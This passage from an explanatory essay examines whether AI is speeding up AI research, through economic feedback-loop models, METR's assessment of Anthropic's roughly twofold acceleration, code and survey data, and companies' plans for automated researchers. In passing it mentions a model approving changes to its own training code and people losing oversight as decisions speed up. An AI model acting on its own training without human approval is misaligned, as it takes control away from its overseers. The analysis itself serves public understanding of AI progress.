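The middle term then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

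Nobody has measured this directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assume that engineers produced no more with AI than without it when the earlier model was released, and four times as much by the time of the later one, the figure Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. For it to reach 1, the gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

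A loop with a strength of 0.56 is too weak to sustain an acceleration, but it can more than double the pace of progress for as long as staff and chips keep growing. Suppose a company hires enough people to make its algorithms 1% more efficient in the long run. The better models add another 0.56%, the models after those add 0.32%, and so on, until the total is about 2.3%.

### How far to trust 0.56

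In a 2026 research note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the people who built the model call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The uplift figure is weak because it comes from engineers estimating their own gains, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only people's tasks, while research also needs chips for experiments. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is no better known. The estimates they collect include 2.5-fold a year for pre-training at the largest scale, 3.5-fold for the whole development process, and another researcher's estimate of tenfold for that whole process. The table shows how much the choice of estimate changes the answer when their other assumptions are kept the same.

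| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Loop strength with a twofold uplift | Loop strength with a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Most of these figures are well below 1, but the last is above 1, and the published evidence does not rule it out. However, research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

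Averaging over 16 points also hides any trend. Early models helped researchers little and recent ones help them considerably, so the later points were probably worth more. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the loop would have reached a strength of 1 over that stretch. Cunningham and colleagues think the response of research effort is probably increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

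Money could also make up the difference. If the core loop contributes 0.56, the economic loops need to contribute only another 0.44 to bring the sum to 1. With a capability response of 6.5, a company whose budget grew by about 7% for each ECI point could supply that just by buying training chips, as long as it could keep buying them at the same price. Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating this larger model to future work, so it's unclear how close the sum already is to 1.

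### Other models of the same threshold

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

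He therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks. Both have to rise quickly. If AI only does more work per chip, work piles up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to divide the same chips among more tasks.

Tadepalli calculates one return for the range of tasks and another for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. He estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks, with uncertainty from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with uncertainty from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates in 49% of his simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

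This is consistent with the figure of 0.56, because Cunningham and colleagues ask how much recent models have helped research so far, while Tadepalli asks whether past trends would eventually sustain an acceleration if they continued. His 49% is not a forecast, because he leaves out shortages of chips for training and for experiments, either of which could stop the acceleration. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the return to research in three fields of AI. If AI did all the research, those returns held and nothing else slowed the work, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

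A third model, from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), deals more directly with what an observer would see. Burtsev compares how much a gain in AI's research ability adds to later research with how much harder the next gain has become. Once the first exceeds the second, gains grow from one generation of models to the next. Progress speeds up only gradually at this threshold, so a company could cross it before anyone noticed an acceleration. Lots of money, chips and staff can also produce very fast progress below the threshold. The steepness of a line on a benchmark chart is therefore poor evidence of whether the threshold has been crossed.

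Burtsev also considers several companies that learn from one another. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two companies leads to a further gain of 0.7 at that company and 0.4 at the other. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a strength of 1.1. Auditors who examined each company separately would conclude that both were below the threshold.

### Davidson's models

The models above mostly treat the economy as fixed. Several years earlier, Tom Davidson had tried to include it in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written while he worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

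He guessed that the second kind would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips. Investment by people alone would close that gap in about eight years. When he let AI automate part of the research, his best guess fell to about five years, and the median across his simulations was about three. One simulation in ten took less than ten months, and another one in ten more than 12 years.

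In this model, when AI raises economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training runs also grows four percentage points faster. But this effect is small compared with the others. Davidson expected the largest training run's share of the world's chips to triple each year until it reached a limit, whatever happened to GDP. He also assumed that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole. By the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive work, he thought it might be doing 40% of the cognitive work in AI research.

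The three years refer to what AI could do, and Davidson's model ignores the delay before people use it. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that actual use would grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% in about ten years, if people kept AI under control. He expected much shorter delays within AI research. An AI company might also prefer to use its chips to develop better models rather than to serve customers.

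Even so, he gave only about a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before there was AI that could disempower humanity. So he thought some economic effect would probably come first, even without counting AI's work on AI research. That effect might not be much of a warning, because $3 trillion is about what the world economy gains in an ordinary year. If the effect built up over several years, economists could easily disagree about whether it was there.

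The newer model, from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), covers several kinds of research at once. Progress in one field raises productivity in the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation that automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth heads towards infinity within six years. No real economy could do this, so the simulation is best read as showing a very large acceleration.

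Davidson and colleagues assume in their simulation that AI transforms research first, so the simulation isn't evidence for that order. They find that very limited use of AI in the rest of the economy need not hold the process back, and that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the other tasks quickly enough.

The research organisation Forethought has roughly estimated the odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration alone once AI has automated AI research. The odds are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and technology, and 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips, the loop most likely to work, requires factories, power stations and construction crews. If AI progress depends on that loop, people outside the companies will have far more to see and object to while it is happening.

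### What could tie research back to the economy

Chips for experiments are the most disputed bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and other training that didn't go directly into a public product.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far research labour can make up for a shortage of chips, a figure Erdil and Barnett had to borrow from manufacturing. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but their two versions of the model gave conflicting answers. Chan and colleagues explain that much depends on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce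 an intelligence explosion, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

There may be a similar problem with training. Some algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they are too advanced for the available computing power, and capabilities stop improving until the company gets more chips. They also point out that researchers may have found improvements for large training runs because those were the runs they were planning. A company short of chips would have good reason to look for improvements that work in smaller runs.

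Either shortage would make research depend on chip factories and electricity, and therefore on people who can refuse to cooperate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But until spending becomes very large, this bottleneck makes AI research depend only on the investment boom, which can continue while productivity stays flat.

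A shortage of data could tie broad AI capabilities to the wider economy more closely than it would tie AI research. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In programming and mathematics, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work, and an AI agent can test a change to a training method in much the same way. Other skills may need the slow real-world use that Reed describes.

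Human judgement is a different kind of limit. If AI eliminates nine hours of a ten-hour research task, the work goes ten times as fast, but it can't go any faster until AI can also do the last hour's work, which may be deciding which problem is worth attention. Some evidence suggests that AI runs out of ideas sooner than people do. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt, while human contributors kept finding improvements at a higher cost. Cunningham and colleagues caution that agents could also cause a short spurt by improving only one part of a process. If two steps each account for half the cost of training, making one of them free only doubles efficiency.

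This limit keeps people inside the company involved in the choices that matter most, which gives them more chance to notice a mistake. It doesn't connect research to shops, hospitals or GDP. Competition gives the company a reason to remove the limit as soon as it can.

Training runs also take months, and Epoch AI argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay an explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the length of each improvement cycle is a neglected factor in how any explosion would unfold. In Burtsev's model, if each generation of models turns a small gain into one that is 20% larger, and a generation takes six months, the gain can grow by at most 44% a year, however much the company spends. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or get more out of each generation. Such delays give managers and regulators more time, but they don't make the economy change first.

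### How far behind the economy could be

Economists also model the step from capability to output, with widely varying results. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, calculate three paths for the United States to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the most extreme, it does almost half of today's cognitive work, and GDP grows by 15% a year. The difference comes largely from their assumptions about AI's progress and disruptiveness. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but think it more reasonable to expect growth of 4% or 5% over the next 10 to 15 years, because the effects arrive after long and variable lags.

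To illustrate with invented numbers what such a lag means when research speeds up, suppose the economy always uses AI that is three years old. Call the progress AI made in a year before the speedup an "old-rate year". At first the economy is three old-rate years behind the best models. Then research doubles its pace.

| Years since research doubled its pace | Age of the AI in general use | How far the economy is behind, in old-rate years |
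|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 years | 3 |
| 1 | 3 years | 4 |
| 2 | 3 years | 5 |
| 3 | 3 years | 6 |

If AI research doubles in speed while firms still take three years to adopt new AI, then after three years the economy is six years behind research instead of three, measured at the old rate of progress. Throughout that time, firms use AI developed before the speed-up, so even perfect measurements of its economic effects would not show that research had accelerated.

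The pace of research can double without a self-sustaining acceleration. On the arithmetic above, a core loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually be enough. Firms don't all share one lag, and programmers may use a new model on the day it comes out. Better AI could also be easier to adopt, as Christiano expects. If the lag fell from three years to 18 months while research ran at twice its old pace, the economy would again be behind by three years of research at the old pace.

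## What measurements inside AI companies show

The doubled pace in that example is close to a real estimate. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, November 2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. Other figures from Anthropic range from fourfold to fiftyfold, while Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up.

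Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. A company can measure how much code its staff produce, ask them how much more they get done, or track how quickly its models improve. A huge increase in code may speed up model improvement only modestly, because research also needs chips and judgement.

### How much code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The Decoder's headline about the same post put the share at over 90%, while Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes the company's August risk report, which describes it only as a "large majority". The exact share is of limited importance, because a company could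 have AI write all its code and still progress no faster if writing code wasn't what limited its progress.

The volume of code is a little more informative. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. In a note for METR on what these figures imply, Kwa (2026) reports that it then rose to 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the one after. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, though it adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines.

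One reason for the overstatement is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In a METR trial of early-2025 tools, ten developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. Their finished changes were somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI.

People also write code they would never have bothered with before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but presumably nobody would have spent four years on them, so Anthropic didn't save four years of work. Kwa gives smaller examples from METR, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

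Claude's code seems to be good enough. Many of Anthropic's staff thought it was worse than their own in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. On its most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged which attempts succeeded.

### From code to research

Kwa's question is how much more research people get done when they produce eight times as much code. He assumes at first that AI helps with nothing else. In his simplest model,

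research output = (code)^*b* × (other work)^(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If that share was half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

The answer depends little on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments, because the eightfold figure already reflects how people chose to spend their time. If extra code were of little use by itself, researchers would spend their time on other things, and they could produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster. If extra code were almost as useful as any other work, they would code all day, and a smaller speed-up would explain the eightfold increase.

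| How easily code can replace other research work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| To some extent | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| Easily | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07-fold |

Kwa then calculates that if AI code is 1.8 times as long as human code for the same job, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up routine code much more than important code, the gain in research falls to about twofold. His central estimate is 2.5. Others at METR disagree. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way most helps research, which he admits is doubtful, because coding with AI is fun and people may do more of it than they should.

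Even a correct figure for researchers' gain from AI would overstate the company's gain, because research also needs chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the gain in labour to the power of 0.55 to estimate the gain in research speed. By this rule, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling research speed takes a 3.5-fold gain in labour. This helps explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" a doubling of its progress, even though its engineers were already producing several times as much code.

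### What staff report about themselves

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its model Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded extra tasks such as making diagrams and long-postponed cleanup. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the general claim plausible.

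Outsiders were more sceptical. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research explains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI altogether in exchange for technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

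The best-known reason for doubt is the METR trial mentioned above. METR randomly decided which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The trial involved models from early 2025 and people who had little practice with them, so the slowdown isn't evidence of how Claude affects the work of Anthropic's engineers in late 2026. But the trial did show that people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them. METR can't easily repeat it, because developers now depend on AI so much that too few will agree to work without it.

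Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in the value of the work was only between 1.4 and 2 times. The two can differ because, for example, producing three drafts in the time of one doesn't triple the value of the final version. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. This rise is steady but much smaller than the rise in code.

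Surveys can mislead in the other direction too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the survey was little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

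By autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). That is roughly the gain that Cunningham and colleagues' model required for a self-sustaining acceleration, but they calculated it for an earlier, weaker AI model. AI has progressed since then, so the same gain now amounts to less per point of progress. The figure is also a self-report, and a more informal one than the March poll.

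### Tests on research tasks

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

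This is good evidence because the speed is timed and doesn't depend on anyone's impression. But the task is unusually favourable to AI because the goal is fixed in advance, each attempt takes few resources, and Claude finds out at once whether a change worked. The starting code also had much more room for improvement than the training code that Anthropic's engineers have spent years refining, so the company's main training runs are unlikely to become 52 times as fast.

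In a second experiment, which gave the AI more freedom, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

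Anthropic also tried to measure judgement, which most people consider the hardest part of research to automate. It reviewed sessions in which its researchers investigated an open-ended problem with Claude, such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to each of those moments and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

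Anthropic deliberately chose moments when a person had made a poor choice, so this result doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. Claude might have done worse at the far more numerous moments when the researcher was right. The comparison between models is fairer, since they were all tested on the same 129 moments, but with so few cases either percentage could be off by about eight points by chance. A judge from the same family of models may also favour the kind of suggestion that Claude tends to make.

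Anthropic argues that judgement may not limit research much, because great ideas come years apart and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could speed up research a lot while people still choose its direction.

Tests like these are also reaching the limit of what they can measure. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, about the most METR could measure without writing new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from METR's tests of public models in November that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

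### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All the evidence so far concerns what goes into research. One can also check directly whether the models are improving faster, which is the main approach in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside study of the question to date.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 staff and went through internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. They could see scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the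 data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's main estimate is that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
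|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 1.4 in the third row is the most important challenge to the headline figure. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or other companies may tune their models for tests more than Anthropic does, in which case the scores for Anthropic alone are the better guide. The gap could also mean that Anthropic sped up more than its rivals.

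*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The internal scores make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, when Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise continued at its old rate. People outside the company, who could see only the public models, could have argued exactly that, and would have had good reason to doubt an acceleration that people inside could see.

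METR's estimate covers what it calls well-specified tasks, which have a clear right answer. Most of the tests in the index are of that kind, and Lorica notes that it's unclear how far the finding applies to messier real-world work. If it doesn't apply there, the acceleration is the narrow kind that Cunningham and colleagues expected.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can also speed up by buying more chips, hiring better people or having a run of good ideas. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7 at that share, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2.

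METR is confident that faster growth in computing for training does not explain the speed-up. It thinks other causes probably played a larger part at the start, in late 2025. The figures for code support this, because engineers were then producing only 2.5 times as much code as before. By Kwa's method, that makes researchers about 1.6 times as productive and research about 1.3 times as fast, well short of a doubling.

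Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has really doubled the pace. Her argument goes like this:

1. Models improve because companies train them with more chips and because researchers find better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve by more than twice the old rate to double the total. She puts it at two to three times.
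2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, which makes it four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she thinks, it may need to be about ten times.

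She points out that a tenfold gain would be like giving a researcher ten days for every calendar day, which is worth much more than having ten researchers. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

Staff report a similar figure, which Cotra finds encouraging for her calculation. But a tenfold gain by October is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the spring. AI's help may have grown very quickly over the summer, or spread to work other than coding, which Kwa left out. Or the pace of progress may not have doubled. Suppose chips and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress. For total progress to be 1.4 times as fast, algorithms would then have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and by Cotra's second step that takes only about a threefold gain in labour. The estimate of 1.4 therefore fits the evidence from code better than a doubling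 does.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. It also had the right to say where Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

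Anthropic's redactions hide METR's reasons for crediting AI with 80% of the acceleration and for concluding that no obvious bottleneck would stop a further acceleration over the next year. The second conclusion matters a great deal for the growth models in the previous section. Readers can still see and criticise the argument about test scores.

According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it all together. It's also hard to guess how any selective redaction would have biased the published evidence, because Anthropic was about to offer its shares to the public and had reason to want to look fast but not reckless.

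The people who reached this finding had not expected it, which makes it more credible. Mowshowitz, who was not surprised himself, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. However, Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes the judgement of "about twice as fast" to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

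### Just below two

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic has made a commitment that depends on it. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress." Anthropic meets it when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI.

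In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version, which METR also read, was a speedup of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

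METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Anthropic later said, in the document it filed to sell shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

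The available measurements are too imprecise to show whether the company has crossed the threshold of two. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be well below or well above two. The answer therefore depends on who makes the judgement, and so far that has been Anthropic.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), however, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing and more investment in the organisation.

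AI writes most of the code at both companies, but only one reports a large acceleration in research. This is the clearest sign that the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to the pace of research. The companies may use AI differently, and they use different indexes, so the comparison can't show which is more typical.

Google DeepMind's position may also be changing. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*), Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He used the term loosely to mean AI that helps build its successors. The company could have sped up in the weeks between the October report and the interview, but the report deserves more weight because only the report included measurements.

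Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's statements agree more with Anthropic's. But the hundredfold rise that OpenAI reported in July was in the share of its research computing used to run coding models. This shows how heavily its researchers use AI, and Google DeepMind's report suggests that heavy use can accompany a large acceleration or none.

### Faster research and who directs it

At least one frontier company is probably improving its models faster than before, at least on tasks with clear answers, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. A factor of about two is possible, but 1.4 fits the public evidence at least as well. For the other companies, the evidence is thin or points the other way. Even a factor of 1.4 would mean that the economy is falling further behind the models inside Anthropic, for the reason given at the end of the previous section.

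A faster pace also leaves less time for each decision. If Anthropic has made about two years' progress in one, its managers have had one year to settle two years' worth of questions about what to train, what to test and what to allow the new models to do. They may have settled them all carefully, but at that pace a board, regulator or safety team that meets as often as before will see the models change about twice as much between meetings.

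Almost none of these measurements show who makes the decisions. A company could double its pace while people still approved every experiment, or it could let a model approve changes to its own training code, as the managers at Northfield did, without progressing any faster. Even the test on 129 research decisions compared suggestions and did not measure whether researchers would have followed Claude's advice.

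The closest figure comes from Google DeepMind's report, in which about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is somewhat reassuring, but correcting one line might count the same as planning the whole experiment. The figure also leaves out decisions that never appear as code, such as how to divide the chips or when to delay a launch.

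## Which choices companies have made, and who could have objected

Frontier companies make thousands of decisions a year and publish very few. For a handful, the record is good enough to establish when the company made the decision, who outside the company knew, what the decision ruled out and how hard it would be to undo. These aren't a representative sample, because companies like to announce decisions that make them look ambitious or careful.

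### OpenAI's dates for an automated researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a livestream that the company could plausibly have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

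OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that the company had met the first target date. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) describes the "researcher" as a system that would choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. The 2028 goal is therefore to delegate some decisions about what to research as well as the work itself, although OpenAI says people would still supervise.

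Outsiders had unusually long notice, 11 months for the first goal and 29 for the second. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls the whole project of having AI improve itself "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, is calmer. He says models have helped build their successors for years, and that attempts to make them train better models have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

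But OpenAI didn't need anyone's agreement, and no legislature had decided whether or how to pursue full self-improvement before Altman announced the dates. The company now says that this decision must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices".

The targets alone ruled out very little. OpenAI could drop them tomorrow with some embarrassment and wasted preparation. It might have automated its research just as quickly without them, in which case Altman was mostly describing an existing decision.

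OpenAI also sets its own goals and risk thresholds and judges whether it has reached them. When it launched its GPT-5.6 models in late June, it said that none of them reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its risk framework. Ten weeks later it said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. Both statements can be true, because the goal and the threshold are different tests and the company had newer models by September.

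### A hundredfold rise in internal use

Companies make some important changes without ever deciding on them at a single meeting. OpenAI's growing internal use of coding models was probably one such change. In July 2026, the company reported that the share of its research computing used to run these models had risen a hundredfold in six months. That means it doubled about every four weeks. The share must have started at 1% or less, because it can't exceed 100%. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds a similar pace in the value of researchers' use, measured at the prices customers pay.

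At those prices, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computing a day by mid-August, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Presumably managers made chips available, researchers found the agents useful, and use grew. Outsiders heard about it after six months of growth. Somebody inside must have weighed the trade-off, because a chip running a coding agent can't run an experiment or serve a customer at the same time.

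A company can reassign chips quickly, but habits may be harder to change. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix failing experiments. Attendance has fallen this year because agents are good at this troubleshooting, and one team has ended its sessions so it can work on other improvements. The change is small and probably efficient, but it was through changes like this that Northfield's engineers, in the example at the start, lost their understanding of their own systems without ever deciding to.

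### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause in certain circumstances even if its rivals did not. In November, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that critics had cited the decision in support of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, as of June, Anthropic argued that such a pause by one company alone would only change who was in the lead. It preferred a system in which several companies in several countries could slow down together and check that the others had done so.

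This argument is reasonable if a less careful rival is close behind. It is weaker for a company with a comfortable lead, which could slow down somewhat and stay in front. It also leaves out that outsiders can cite a unilateral promise. Critics who think Anthropic should pause must now persuade the company that pausing is wise, whereas before February they could also have argued that it had already agreed to pause.

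This decision reopened options that Anthropic had closed for itself, whereas most of the decisions here ruled options out. Anthropic could do this because it had written the promise, and nobody outside the company had the standing to hold it to the old version. It could quickly restore the old wording, though people would probably trust a second promise less than the first.

It's hard to show that the change has made any difference so far. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the old commitments might not have led to a pause. They would have mattered most when the risk was high and a rival was close, which is also when a company is most tempted to rewrite them.

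### A two-week pause and a shelved model

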